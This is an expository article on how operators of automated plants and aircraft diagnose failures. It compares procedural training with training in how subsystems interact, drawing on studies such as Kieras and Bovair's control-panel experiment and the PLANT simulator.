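# Operators' causal understanding of automated systems and the diagnosis of failures in emergencies

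## What operators know and what an emergency asks of them

Pilots, ships' engineers and the control-room crews of refineries and power stations spend most of their working hours supervising automatic controllers, which hold an altitude, a temperature or a pressure. These operators watch the system, change settings and step in when something fails. Their causal understanding is their knowledge of how the automatic subsystems work and affect one another. Since about 1960, researchers have tested whether teaching this knowledge makes operators better at handling failures, and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made the question urgent.

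In normal operation, it often makes no difference whether operators understand how a system works. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, give the example of the telephone, since almost everyone can place a call but very few people know how the network connects it. Kieras and Bovair expected knowledge of a device's inner workings to help when learned procedures aren't enough, such as when troubleshooting or keeping the device working despite a malfunction.

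### Detecting, stabilising, diagnosing, recovering

*On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985), a review of research on how people represent the systems they work with, describes the operator of an automated system as someone who detects, diagnoses and compensates for failures. Compensating includes both stabilisation and recovery, so it is better to count four tasks. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Stabilisation is keeping the system within safe limits, whether or not anyone has identified the fault. Diagnosis is identifying the fault that produces the observed symptoms. Recovery is returning the system to normal running, or to a shutdown state in which it can safely stay. A crew may do these tasks out of order, and may leave diagnosis for engineers to do later.

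Automation can delay operators in noticing that something is wrong. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes autopilots that silently correct for icing or engine trouble until they can correct almost no further, so the crew takes over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter also studied automation surprises, in which automation does something its operator did not expect. Many involve the automation's mode, which determines what it controls, which data it uses and how it responds to an input. The same turn of a knob can therefore have different effects in different modes. Crews mostly noticed these surprises from the aircraft's behavior, for example when it flew through the altitude at which they expected it to level off, and seldom from the displays. The danger was greatest where the automation acted without a new instruction, gave weak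 feedback, and worked in ways the crew only partly understood. Operators who cannot predict what the automation will do next have trouble noticing when it does the wrong thing.

Operators can stabilise a system without a diagnosis because many different faults threaten the same few quantities. A nuclear crew that keeps the reactor core under water and carries its heat away gains time, whichever pipe or valve has failed. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, made this an explicit aim in *Task HF4*, a programme to give operators procedures for controlling an upset before they know what started it. The usual tool is the symptom-based emergency procedure, which the crew chooses by observed readings and can follow without a diagnosis. Under the scheme of the United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, operators first confirm that the automatic protection has acted, then work through a fixed series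 of checks to select a procedure, then follow it until the plant is in a lasting safe state or experts can step in. The agency calls the second step diagnosing the situation, but the crew can complete it without identifying the fault.

Some plants keep both kinds of procedure. *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State* (Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues) describes one set at the Point Lepreau nuclear station in Canada for upsets whose cause the crew recognises, and another for when critical safety readings are outside their limits.

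Stabilising without a diagnosis fails when the right action depends on the cause. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, an American technical report, raises the concern that a crew watching only a few safety functions will see the same symptoms in quite different accidents. If the response to one accident would make another worse, the crew needs at least a partial diagnosis before it acts. Stabilisation can also fail because the undiscovered fault keeps using up the water, fuel or time it depends on, or has disabled the control that the procedure calls for. These problems are hardest to handle in an unfamiliar failure, meaning a fault, or combination of faults, that the operator has not practised and no procedure describes. A symptom-based procedure may still work in such a failure, since the readings can match those in the procedure even when nobody foresaw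 the fault.

### Causal and procedural knowledge

Procedural knowledge is knowing which controls to operate, in what order and on what cue, with or without knowing why. Causal knowledge is knowing how subsystems work and affect one another. Researchers also call causal knowledge system knowledge, principles, how-it-works knowledge or a device model.

An invented example shows the difference. A closed tank holds a liquid that evaporates easily. One automatic subsystem pumps chilled water through a coil in the tank to keep the liquid cool, and another opens a vent to keep the pressure down. A filter in the water line clogs. The pump still turns at the commanded speed, which is all the cooling controller measures, so no cooling alarm sounds. Less water flows, the liquid warms, more of it evaporates and the pressure climbs. The pressure controller opens the vent until it is fully open, and then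 the high-pressure alarm goes off. The alarm comes from the venting subsystem even though the fault is in the cooling. Coupling is this dependence of one subsystem's behaviour on another's, so that a fault in one shows up in others.

An operator with procedural knowledge has learned to respond to a high-pressure alarm by opening the emergency vent by hand and then inspecting the ordinary one. The pressure falls and the tank is stable for now, but the inspection finds no fault because the ordinary vent is working, and the liquid keeps warming and boiling away. An operator with causal knowledge can reason backwards from pressure to evaporation, temperature and finally cooling, then check the water flow and switch to a spare line.

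Now suppose the pressure had risen because a stuck inlet valve was overfilling the tank. The alarm would be the same, but opening the emergency vent would push liquid into a pipe that can only take gas. A careful author could add a line to the procedure telling the operator to check the liquid level before opening the vent. The author's causal knowledge would then let the operator act correctly without knowing why, as it would in every other case the author thought of.

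The second operator reasons with a mental model, which is a person's representation of a system. Rouse and Morris define it as what lets people describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and present state, and predict its future states. They concede that this definition hardly distinguishes a mental model from knowledge in general. A mental model can also be wrong or incomplete, and instruction does not reliably correct it. Rouse and Morris cite studies of physics students who kept pre-Newtonian ideas about motion after college courses had taught them better ones.

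### How deep causal knowledge goes

Causal knowledge varies in depth. The deepest is component physics, which explains why the liquid's vapour pressure rises with temperature and how the pump moves water. A block diagram of dependencies is less deep. For the tank, it would show that the pump and filter determine water flow, which determines temperature, which in turn determines pressure. The shallowest is a rule of thumb, such as "if the pressure climbs and the vent is fine, look at the cooling". This rule is nearly a procedure, and it helps only with the fault it names.

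The dispute about training is mostly about the middle level, which is the level Kieras and Bovair taught. Their participants learned to operate a control panel for an imaginary starship weapon, and one group first studied a diagram of how power passed from the ship through a booster to either of two accumulators and on to the weapon. The lesson covered which light went with which part and that parts sometimes fail, but not how a booster works. Kieras and Bovair argued that a device model helps if the user can work out from it what to do, and that this matters much more than the model's depth. A model can also mislead a user who has learned it wrongly, and for a very complex system it may take more effort to learn than it is worth.

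Much of the older evidence comes from training in general theory. According to Rouse and Morris, the "principles" in technical training usually meant subjects such as thermodynamics, heat transfer and fluid mechanics. A disappointing result from such a course is weak evidence against teaching operators which subsystems depend on which.

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø laboratory, offered a finer scale in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), based on recordings of people thinking aloud while they repaired computers and ran process plants. Its five levels, from lowest to highest, are the physical form of the parts, their physical workings, standard functions such as heat transfer or a control loop, the causal structure with its flows of mass, energy and information, and the purpose of the whole. Rasmussen observed that people looking for a fault reason down from purpose to establish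 what a part should be doing, and up from physical causes to explain what it is actually doing. In the tank, an operator can infer from the purpose that water should be carrying heat away, and from the clogged filter why it is not. The operator can connect these two lines of reasoning on a block diagram.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

Rasmussen's better-known distinction, in the same paper, is between three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action that runs without conscious attention, like riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored rule that fits a familiar situation. The rule may come from experience, a colleague or a written instruction, and the person can usually state it. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule fits. The person then has to set a goal explicitly, think up plans and test them, either by trial and error on the real system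 or by using a mental model.

Operators can treat the same instrument reading as a signal, a sign or a symbol, as Rasmussen illustrates with a flowmeter. An operator holding the needle at its set point treats the reading as a continuous signal. An operator who has learned that a certain reading with the valve shut means "recalibrate the meter" treats it as a sign, a cue for a stored action. If the recalibrated meter still shows flow through a closed valve, the operator has no rule left to apply and has to treat the reading as a symbol, reasoning about its cause, which may be a leak.

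That last shift is difficult because operators may keep searching for a rule when none applies. Reasoning is also slow and narrow, since a person can attend to only a few links of a causal network at a time and tends to follow one chain without going back to try another. According to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), an essay on the blog Surfing Complexity, the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by the same three levels: slips and lapses in skilled action, mistakes in using rules, and mistakes in reasoning. At the tank, an operator might, respectively, grab the wrong handle, open the vent of an overfull tank because the high-pressure procedure calls for it, or blame a working vent because their mental model leaves out the cooling.

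Procedural training prepares operators for rule-based behaviour, but they need causal knowledge for knowledge-based behaviour. A good symptom-based procedure lets a crew keep following rules even when the fault is new to them.

### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers cannot inspect a mental model directly, so they set written tests, ask operators to explain an event or say how they would handle it, have them think aloud as they work, or give them faults and record how well they cope. These methods often give conflicting results.

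A written test measures what a person can state without time pressure. Rouse and Morris cite a 1959 study of electronics troubleshooting by Williams and Whitmore, in which trainees knew more theory but were worse at troubleshooting immediately after their course than three years later. Explanations may not match what people do. In experiments by Rouse, Morris and a colleague, people controlling a simulated process did not act as they had said they would, possibly because they had described what they thought they should do. Thinking aloud gives much better evidence of what someone is attending to than of how they are reasoning, and it works poorly for spatial knowledge. Air traffic controllers, for example, had trouble putting their "picture" of the traffic into words. Performance on faults comes closest to what matters in an emergency, but it depends on more than understanding, since an operator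 with a sound mental model will still fail if they look at the wrong gauge.

The experiment in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention* (Sauer, Hockey and Wastell, 2000) used several of these methods on the same people. Participants ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with five tightly coupled automatic subsystems, after training that stressed either procedures or how the subsystems interact. The researchers scored participants' understanding from a questionnaire, from thinking aloud and from how they handled three especially awkward faults. In one, the cooler and its control panel failed together, and a participant who understood the couplings could cool the cabin by letting in liquid nitrogen.

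On a scale of 0 to 6, the group that had learned the interactions averaged 2.6 in the first session and the procedure group averaged 0.7. Yet cabin conditions were out of limits 3.7 per cent of the time for the first group and 4.6 per cent for the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 17 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants who knew the interactions also switched more subsystems to manual than they could manage, which Sauer and colleagues saw as a reason why better understanding might not have led to better control.

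### Three positions

Operators can also get causal information from a diagnostic aid, which is a display, help facility or program that supplies such information or proposes a diagnosis during a failure. Vicente and Rasmussen's *Ecological Interface Design* sets out a theory that displays should support all three levels of behaviour without forcing the operator to work at a higher level than the task requires.

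Supporters of teaching procedures argue that operators can keep a system safe in almost any emergency by responding to clear cues with well-practised actions, and that further theory adds little they can use. Supporters of teaching causal knowledge argue that procedures cover only the emergencies their writers foresaw, so operators must know how the subsystems affect one another to handle the rest. Others argue that people under pressure cannot be relied on to recall and apply a mental model, so the display should show operators the causal dependencies when they need them.

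## The case for teaching controls and procedures

An operator in an emergency has little time, and the first steps seldom depend on the cause of the failure. Supporters of teaching procedures argue that engineers can foresee most dangerous failures and write the responses in advance, and that a good procedure works even if operators never identify the fault. They add that causal knowledge takes up training time, fades when operators do not use it, and can lead them to a wrong diagnosis.

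On this view, causal knowledge belongs with the engineers who write the procedures. They have months to study drawings and run simulations, while the crew may have only minutes. Boeing assumed that an existing procedure would cover a failure of MCAS, an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down, and left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manuals.

### Foreseen and unforeseen failures

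Experience in the process industries gives some support to the claim that engineers can foresee what crews will face. *Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986) reports that instructions and established practice cover nearly 100 per cent of normal and slightly disturbed situations. Serious disturbances are rare, and crews have brought the plant to a safe state in most of them. In a very few, the crew could not solve the problem and an accident followed.

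Goodstein gives no counts, and groups crews that followed general instructions with crews that worked out their own response. The larger difficulty is that the accidents come from the few events that procedures do not cover. Goodstein also concludes from Three Mile Island that instructions written for the biggest accidents a plant's designers considered will not necessarily cover less critical ones. Rouse and Morris add that nobody can test a procedure against a situation that nobody has anticipated, so its author cannot promise that it will work.

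Supporters reply that a procedure can cover an unforeseen failure if it tells the crew what state to reach. Goodstein describes such general instructions, which usually end in a full or partial shutdown. Operators take pride in keeping production running and may hesitate to stop a plant before they know why they should. The instructions also have to be specific enough to act on, and nuclear engineers put most of their effort into this after 1979.

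### A nuclear procedure, step by step

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, American crews typically had to identify an accident first and then find the procedure for it. The guidelines the industry later wrote for Westinghouse reactors show how newer procedures work. In these reactors, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to make the steam that drives the turbine.

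A crew starts the opening procedure when the reactor shuts down automatically or when emergency pumps begin to inject water into it. Neither condition requires the crew to know why. Operators then make four checks from memory:

1. The control rods are in and the nuclear reaction is dying away.
2. The turbine has stopped drawing steam.
3. The emergency electrical supply is live.
4. The emergency injection is running, if the plant needs it.

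The written version has two columns. The left column gives an action and the expected reading, and the right column gives the action to take if that reading does not appear. For example, if the rods have not gone in, the operator shuts the reactor down by hand. If that fails, the crew moves to a separate procedure for a reactor that will not shut down.

Later, the opening procedure branches. If the pressure in one steam generator is falling out of control, the crew goes to the procedure for a broken steam or feedwater pipe. If there is radiation on the steam side, it goes to the procedure for a tube leaking reactor water into the steam. If pressure, radiation or water level is rising in the containment building, it goes to the procedure for a loss of reactor coolant. The crew has now made a coarse diagnosis by comparing readings with the written procedure. It knows which barrier has failed,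 but not which weld or valve.

Meanwhile, one crew member repeatedly checks six safety functions in a fixed order of priority: stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, removing heat through the steam generators, protecting the reactor vessel and its pipes, protecting the containment building, and keeping the right amount of water in the system. For each function, a short series of yes-or-no questions leads to a colour from green to red. If a function is red, the crew stops its current work and starts the procedure for restoring that function. If two are red, the crew starts with the one that has higher priority.

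Suppose feedwater stops reaching the steam generators. The third function turns red, and the crew tries every available source in turn. If the steam generators run too low in the meantime, they open relief valves on the reactor and let the injection pumps push cool water through the core. They can do this without learning why the feedwater stopped.

Procedures contain the causal knowledge of the people who wrote them. For example, a high water level in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, is not sufficient reason to turn off the injection pumps, because steam elsewhere in the system can push water up into it. The crew must also confirm that the reactor's cooling water is well below its boiling point, that pressure is steady or rising, and that there is a way to remove heat.

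Some steps still call for judgement. Steam generator pressure also falls when the crew is deliberately cooling the plant, so "falling out of control" means a fall that the crew's own actions do not explain. The procedure for lost feedwater carries a warning not to use it when operators have reduced the flow on purpose. To apply either step, a crew has to know how its own actions and the automatic systems should be affecting the readings. It also has to notice when an instrument is wrong, since every branch of the procedure depends on the readings.

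### A cockpit checklist with memory items

Some emergencies leave pilots too little time to consult a handbook. At 35,000 feet, a pilot breathing thin air has roughly 30 to 60 seconds of useful consciousness. Checklists for such emergencies therefore begin with memory items, steps that pilots learn by heart and carry out before opening the handbook.

The Boeing 737's checklist for a loss of cabin pressure applies when a warning horn sounds in flight, a warning light comes on, or the air in the cabin becomes as thin as it is at 10,000 feet. The pilots begin with the following steps, which they do from memory. They put on their oxygen masks and make sure they can hear each other. They switch the pressurisation system from automatic to manual and close the outflow valve, through which air leaves the cabin. If they still cannot control the cabin pressure, they release the passengers' masks and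 begin an emergency descent.

The order of steps in the procedure for lost cabin pressure is a strong argument for procedural training. Pilots put on their oxygen masks first, whether the cause is a valve stuck open, a failed controller or a hole in the fuselage. A pilot who tries to identify the cause before doing so may lose consciousness. The later manual steps can also help with diagnosis, because if closing the valve manually restores the pressure, the automatic control was probably at fault.

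But the pilots have to recognise the event before any memory item can help. On many 737s the same horn also sounds on the ground when the aircraft is not correctly set up for take-off, and pilots are much more likely to have heard it there. In the air they must connect the familiar sound with a different subsystem. They then have to decide whether the cabin pressure is beyond their control, and how far they can safely descend given the terrain.

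### Choosing the right procedure

Choosing a procedure is harder when subsystems are closely coupled, because one fault can set off alarms in several of them, and each alarm may have its own checklist. Designers partly address this by ranking the alarms by urgency. The ranking works well when the most urgent alarm leads to the most useful action, but badly when the urgent alarms all result from a fault whose own alarm is ranked lower.

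The researchers in Goodstein's project concluded that operators need a clear "view of the whole" to select and use the appropriate procedures. They say selection is likely to go wrong early in a disturbance, when only some of the readings have moved. It is also likely to go wrong later, when the symptoms may match a procedure only in part and operators are tempted to fit the information to the fault they already have in mind. Interruptions make both problems worse. Operators who took a course in general rules for diagnosis liked having a structured method for disturbances that few or no instructions covered, although their satisfaction doesn't measure how well they diagnosed.

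A program can do some of the work of choosing a procedure. In *Development of an expert system for abnormal operating procedures*, control-room operators found diagnosis easier and made fewer errors when an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge, quickly suggested likely procedures. This result fits the case for procedures well, because the system gave operators a choice of actions without teaching them how the plant works. It also confirms that choosing the procedure was a source of errors.

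### The PLANT experiment

Nancy Morris and William Rouse compared the two kinds of knowledge directly in *The effects of type of knowledge upon human problem solving* (1985). Participants ran a simulated factory called PLANT (Production Levels and Network Troubleshooting). Morris, Rouse and Fath, in *PLANT* (1985), had designed the task to make people control a changing system while they diagnosed, repaired and compensated for its failures. Jelsma and Bijlstra, in *Process* (1990), describe it as a series of tanks joined by valves. Fluid flows through them and comes out as an unspecified product, and the aim is to produce as much as possible despite faults such as malfunctioning valves.

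All four groups of participants received the same minimal instructions. One group received nothing more, one also learned procedures (guidelines for operating the plant), one also learned principles (the dynamic relationships within the plant), and one learned both. According to Morris's (1983) dissertation on the experiment, *Human Problem Solving in Process Control*, this last group also learned how the principles and procedures were related. Everyone then ran the plant through a variety of situations, keeping up production while diagnosing both familiar and unfamiliar failures.

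The groups that had learned procedures controlled the plant more stably, but learning principles made no apparent difference to performance. The four groups did not differ in how much they produced or how well they diagnosed the unfamiliar failures. Participants had still learned what the researchers taught them, since a written test at the end showed that the groups differed in knowledge. Rouse and Morris report that scores on tests of fundamental understanding did not correlate significantly with control performance.

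The result is stronger evidence against causal instruction than the older evidence from lessons in general theory. Participants in PLANT learned relationships within the system they were about to run, and such knowledge should help most when a failure is unfamiliar.

In their review of the same year, Rouse and Morris attribute such null results to the form of the knowledge and the lack of guidance in using it. They cite experiments with word puzzles and mathematics problems in which a clue or principle helped people only after they were told how and when to use it. Likewise, a participant in PLANT might have known that one tank's level depended on another's but not thought of it when a valve stuck. Morris recommended that training help operators use the knowledge they have. Rouse and Morris's explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the group that learned how principles and procedures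 were related had some of this guidance and still diagnosed unfamiliar failures no better. That group might have improved if it had practised applying the principles to faults instead of only having them explained.

The experiment supports teaching procedures for stabilisation, but participants who had learned procedures were no better at diagnosing unfamiliar failures than those given minimal instructions. All participants started with some idea of how the plant worked, and most adults already know that a tank fills when its outlet is blocked. The extra lesson in principles may therefore have added little that they could not have worked out themselves. Such a lesson might add more in a plant where pressure, temperature and chemical composition affect one another.

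Jelsma and Bijlstra similarly object that results from PLANT may be less valid because the task is so much simpler than running a real plant. PLANT's designers had argued that a task should pose the same kinds of problem as real control work but need not look like it, and had suggested using simple tasks as a filter before more realistic studies. Jelsma and Bijlstra accepted much of this and agreed that traditional training puts too much weight on theory. They built a more realistic simulator, of a column that separates alcohol from water under six automatic controllers, so that researchers could check whether results from simpler tasks still held. A later study of naval engineers disputes Morris and Rouse's conclusion.

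### Rules for finding faults

Instructors can also teach diagnosis as a procedure. Duncan and Shepherd (1975), in *A Simulator and Training Technique for Diagnosing Plant Failures from Control Panels*, developed a simulator and a technique for training people to identify plant failures from control panel readings. Trainees can use such a simulator to practise diagnosing failures they would seldom see at a real plant.

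In 1977 Shepherd, Marshall, Turner and Duncan used panel diagnosis to compare three ways of training. One group practised without any account of how the plant worked, a second first heard a simplified account, and a third heard the account and also learned a set of diagnostic rules. The groups did about equally well on faults they had practised. On new faults, the group with the rules did best, and the account by itself gave no clear advantage. Rouse and Morris count the experiment among several in process control in which teaching theory did not improve performance.

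Supporters of procedures can take this as evidence that operators can diagnose even unfamiliar faults with the right instructions. However, the trainees who did best had also been told how the plant worked. That explanation was not enough without rules, but the experiment did not test whether rules alone would have been enough.

The later version of the method suggests that they would not. Shepherd, in *Training Process Control Skills*, describes a course built on five to ten rules of thumb. One rule is to scan the panel for the likely location of the disturbance. If the plant is not pressurised and does not recycle its products, symptoms travel downstream, so the trainee should look around the abnormal reading furthest upstream. The next rule is to check whether the controls in that area are working properly. If they are, a high level in a vessel and a low flow out of it point to a blocked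 pipe.

Shepherd says that trainees must understand how product and information flow around the plant to interpret the first of these rules. The course therefore begins with how a control loop works, what each unit does and how the units connect. This is causal knowledge at the level of a block diagram. Trainees practise each rule on faults as they learn it. The instructor hides the panel readings and reveals each one only when the trainee asks for it, which exposes anyone who is guessing from the overall pattern.

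Shepherd discourages pattern-matching because it does not carry over to faults that the trainee has never met. Goodstein's report explains that an operator can recognise a fault from its pattern of symptoms only with a stored example of that pattern. The operator can instead locate the fault by comparing each part of the plant with normal operation, which requires only a sound model of the working plant.

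Munley and Patrick (1997), in *Training and transfer of a structural fault-finding strategy*, used flow diagrams of five chemical plants to teach people to work out how the symptoms of a given failure would spread. They wanted trainees to use the plant's layout to interpret symptoms and narrow the search for the fault.

### Moving from one device to another

Operators move between plants and pilots move between aircraft, so trainers want to know what knowledge carries over. Two devices are operationally similar if the same steps work on both. They are conceptually similar if they work the same way inside, even if their controls differ. If most of what people carry over depends on operational similarity, instructors can leave out the mechanism with little loss.

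In an experiment with simulated devices, people learned to operate one device and then had to transfer the procedure to another. Some learned only the operating steps, while others also learned a systematic causal model. The researchers separately varied how closely the corresponding parts of the two devices resembled each other, which strongly affected transfer. The causal model made the first device much easier to learn, but there was weaker evidence that it also helped with the second.

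This only partly supports the case for teaching procedures. Surface resemblance helps when similar-looking parts do similar jobs, but it can mislead an operator when a familiar control does something different on the new device. The finding about the first device is also evidence against the idea that causal instruction adds to the work of learning the steps. It is consistent with an experiment in which Kieras and Bovair had participants work out the operating steps themselves. Those who knew the device model found the steps with almost no wasted effort, while the others relied mostly on trial and error.

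### Training time, forgetting and wrong models

Realistic practice is scarce in most training programmes. According to Shepherd, simulators cost so much that a company rarely buys more than one, and engineers and managers then want it for their own work. Each trainee gets a short time on it after a block of classroom teaching. Shepherd thinks companies teach too much theory partly because it is convenient. An instructor can fairly easily prepare a simplified version of the plant's physics and chemistry and teach it to a whole class at once.

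The argument from cost is therefore mainly about the other training that theory displaces. Shepherd would devote the most training to tasks that are critical, difficult and infrequent, and in which mistakes cannot be corrected, because operators cannot learn these at work. Many emergency tasks fit that description, so an hour of thermodynamics is a poor use of time if it replaces an hour of practising them.

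Trainees can practise using block diagrams and diagnostic rules on still pictures of a control panel or on a personal computer, so they already know how to search for a fault when they reach the full simulator. Shepherd also objects to teaching all the knowledge before any practice, because trainees turn knowledge into skill by using it on problems. Some of the disappointing results from teaching theory may be due to this timing as well as to the content.

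Causal knowledge also fades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, points out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and compares the operator to someone who passed an examination at school and has not thought about the subject since. An operator who watches a reliable automatic system rarely needs to reason about it. Yet Bainbridge also holds that operators need adequate knowledge of the process to devise a successful response to an unusual situation.

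Procedures have some advantage when operators forget their training, because an operator can look up a forgotten step. Memory items, however, must be carried out from memory, and Goodstein warns that operators can forget important but rarely used rules or confuse them with rules for more familiar situations. Refresher practice can help with both procedural and causal knowledge. Causal knowledge may also let an operator reconstruct a forgotten step, or notice that a remembered one makes no sense in the plant's current state.

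The remaining concern is that a little causal knowledge can make an operator confident in a wrong diagnosis. Someone who knows that poor cooling can set off a high-pressure alarm may look for a cooling fault while the real problem, an overfilled tank, gets worse. But operators who aren't taught causes still have mental models. Rouse and Morris point out that adult trainees always arrive with models drawn from other machines and everyday life. They conclude that training has to correct misconceptions as well as supply the right knowledge, which an instructor cannot do by teaching only the steps.

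## The case for teaching how subsystems interact

Operators form mental models whatever their instructors do. Supporters of causal teaching therefore want instructors to teach a correct one, especially for failures that no procedure covers.

### The tasks that designers leave to operators

Bainbridge set out the reasoning behind this view in 1983. Designers who think operators are inefficient and unreliable automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary mixture, and they may get little help with them. One of these tasks is taking over when the automatic system cannot cope. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so operators need more skill than in normal operation.

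Written procedures only partly solve this problem. If a procedure can state exactly what to do for each reading, engineers can often automate the response. The failures left to operators therefore tend to be those that are hardest to write procedures for. Bainbridge adds that employers rely on operators to notice when a procedure does not fit the situation and to work out what is missing. Training operators only to follow instructions does not prepare them for this.

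Operators also need to understand the process to monitor it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's argument that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking for and would be useless if they had to take over.

Training cannot cover faults that nobody has anticipated, so Bainbridge proposed that operators practise solving problems using what is known about the process, for example on simulated rare events that the instructor knows about but the trainee does not. Bainbridge expected trainees to understand and remember little of a theory course without practical exercises. The operators of early automated plants had often learned how the process behaved by running it by hand. Their successors would not have that experience, so they would have to learn this in training.

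Bainbridge also sees a role for drilled responses. Some failures develop within seconds, and only an automatic system can respond to them in time. In slower failures, operators can gain time with thoroughly practised manual actions, then use their knowledge of the process to find the fault. The argument is plausible, but Bainbridge did not compare operators with and without causal knowledge.

### Reasoning from the lights on a panel

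Kieras and Bovair made that comparison with their starship control panel, which is simple enough to show how the reasoning works. Power flows from the ship through an energy booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. A selector connects one accumulator at a time to the phaser bank, which fires. Each accumulator has its own firing button, which works only when the selector is set to that accumulator.

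The panel has four lights. The power light shows that power is arriving from the ship. The booster and main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if that component is receiving power and working. The fourth light flashes when the phaser bank fires. The secondary accumulator has no light.

Suppose the operator has switched on the power and the power light is on. If the lights, switches and wiring are sound, the operator can reason as follows:

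| What the operator sees | What has failed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The booster light is off | The booster | Shut down and report the fault |
| The booster light is on and the main light is off | The main accumulator | Fire from the secondary accumulator; if that does not work, shut down and report |
| Both lights are on, but the weapon does not fire from the main accumulator | The phaser bank | Shut down and report the fault |
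| Both lights are on, but the weapon does not fire from the secondary accumulator | The secondary accumulator, the phaser bank or both | Try the main accumulator |

When the booster fails, the main accumulator's light also goes out because no energy reaches the accumulator. In this small example of coupling, an operator who assumed that each light showed the state of only one part would diagnose two faults when there may be only one.

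If the weapon will not fire from the main accumulator although both lights are on, trying the secondary one is pointless. The main light shows that energy has reached the main accumulator, and both accumulators discharge into the same phaser bank. If the weapon will not fire from the secondary accumulator, however, trying the main one helps with the diagnosis, because a successful shot shows that the phaser bank works and that the secondary accumulator was at fault.

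### What the diagram cost and what it gained

Kieras and Bovair recruited 40 people on a university campus. Half of them, the diagram group, studied the diagram and an explanation of it, and had to pass a test before going on. The other half, the rote group, learned only the steps. Both groups learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions, and practised each until they had performed it correctly three times in a row. They then took three tests: one straight away, one in which they tried to shorten the procedures, and one about a week later.

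The diagram group learned the procedures 28 per cent faster than the rote group, averaging 194 seconds per procedure compared with 270. Over the three tests, the diagram group used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the rote group. After a week, the gap was smaller, at 79 per cent compared with 71 per cent.

The groups differed more in how intelligently they used the panel. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the procedures too long by telling participants to go through the whole firing sequence even when the lights already showed that it could not work. After a week, when a shortcut was possible, the diagram group took it 48 per cent of the time and the rote group 16 per cent. When the booster failed before a shot from the main accumulator, about three-quarters of each group responded correctly. But 72 per cent of the diagram group went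 straight to reporting the fault, compared with 32 per cent of the rote group.

The diagram took an average of 1,141 seconds (about 19 minutes) to learn and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. Three procedures accounted for more than 600 of the seconds saved: the first that participants learned, and the two in which they first had to switch from a failed accumulator to the other one. Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, describes the time spent and the time saved as roughly the same and points out that the lesson could be made more efficient. As taught, though, the lesson saved only two-thirds as much time during training as it took. The remaining third was worth spending only if the better performance afterwards mattered.

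Both groups did badly on the fault that most needed causal reasoning. When the phaser bank failed during an attempt to fire from the main accumulator, only two people in the diagram group (11 per cent) and four in the rote group (21 per cent) responded correctly after a week, so the difference between the groups means little. Most participants in both groups then tried the secondary accumulator. Kieras and Bovair think participants had merged the malfunction procedures into a single rule, which was to try the accumulator they had been told to use and then the other one. Everyone in the diagram group had passed a test on how the parts connect and had practised the correct response to this fault, yet most of them still followed the rule.

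The diagram also seems to have encouraged some participants to conclude, wrongly, that the weapon could not fire, so they never pressed a firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of the diagram group's errors and 5 per cent of the rote group's. An operator who made the same mistake in a real plant would give up on equipment that still worked.

This experiment cannot show whether causal knowledge helps with unfamiliar failures, because participants had practised every fault that appeared in the tests.

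### Which causal knowledge helps

Kieras and Bovair think a device model helps only if people can infer from it what to do. That would explain both the faster learning and the shortcuts, because someone who can make the inference can either remember the next step or work it out.

Kieras and Bovair tested this explanation in their other experiment, in which ten people worked out the operating steps themselves. On their first run through the malfunctions, the five who had studied the diagram tried an average of 9.2 actions per fault, and the other five tried 23.1. Those without the diagram complained that the device was random, and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. By its last run, this group needed 8.2 actions, about the same as the diagram group. Practice eventually made up for not having the diagram, but operators seldom get several attempts at a dangerous fault.

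The journal version of the study, published in 1984, added another experiment, which Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, reports in full. The original lesson had mixed several kinds of information. It told people what connected to what, but it also had an entertaining story and some invented science about why the parts were necessary. The new experiment separated these. Thirty people worked out how to operate the panel in ten situations, after one of four kinds of preparation:

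| Preparation | People | Average actions tried in each situation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither story nor connections | 5 | 24.3 |
| Story and invented physics only | 5 | 17.7 |
| Connections only | 10 | 6.3 |
| Story and connections | 10 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections between the controls, the lights and the internal parts accounted for all of the improvement among people who had that information. The story and the physics had no statistically significant effect, although with only five people in each of the groups without connections, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

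Kieras also wrote a computer program that operated the panel from the same information. It looked for a path that could carry power from the ship to the phaser bank, then set the controls along it. If the weapon did not fire, the program used the lights to infer which part had failed and looked for another path. The points where it had to make inferences partly predicted where participants paused. The program needed only the block diagram and some general rules about how power flows, which supports the view that people can manage with fairly shallow causal knowledge.

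That conclusion applies best to devices like the panel, in which power either reaches a part or does not. In a chemical plant or a reactor, many of the connections are physical processes. In the earlier tank example, cooling affects the pressure because a warmer liquid evaporates faster. An operator needs at least that much physics to draw the diagram, and more to judge how quickly the pressure will rise. The panel experiment also used invented physics, so it cannot show that real physics is useless.

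In the later summary, Kieras gives two conditions for teaching people how a device works. The knowledge must be specific enough for them to infer the exact steps, and inferring the steps must have some advantage over learning them by rote. Many earlier attempts to show that such knowledge helps people use text editors had failed, and Kieras suspects that the lessons were too general. The first condition may also explain why principles did not help participants in the PLANT experiment, if they could not work out what to do next from what they knew.

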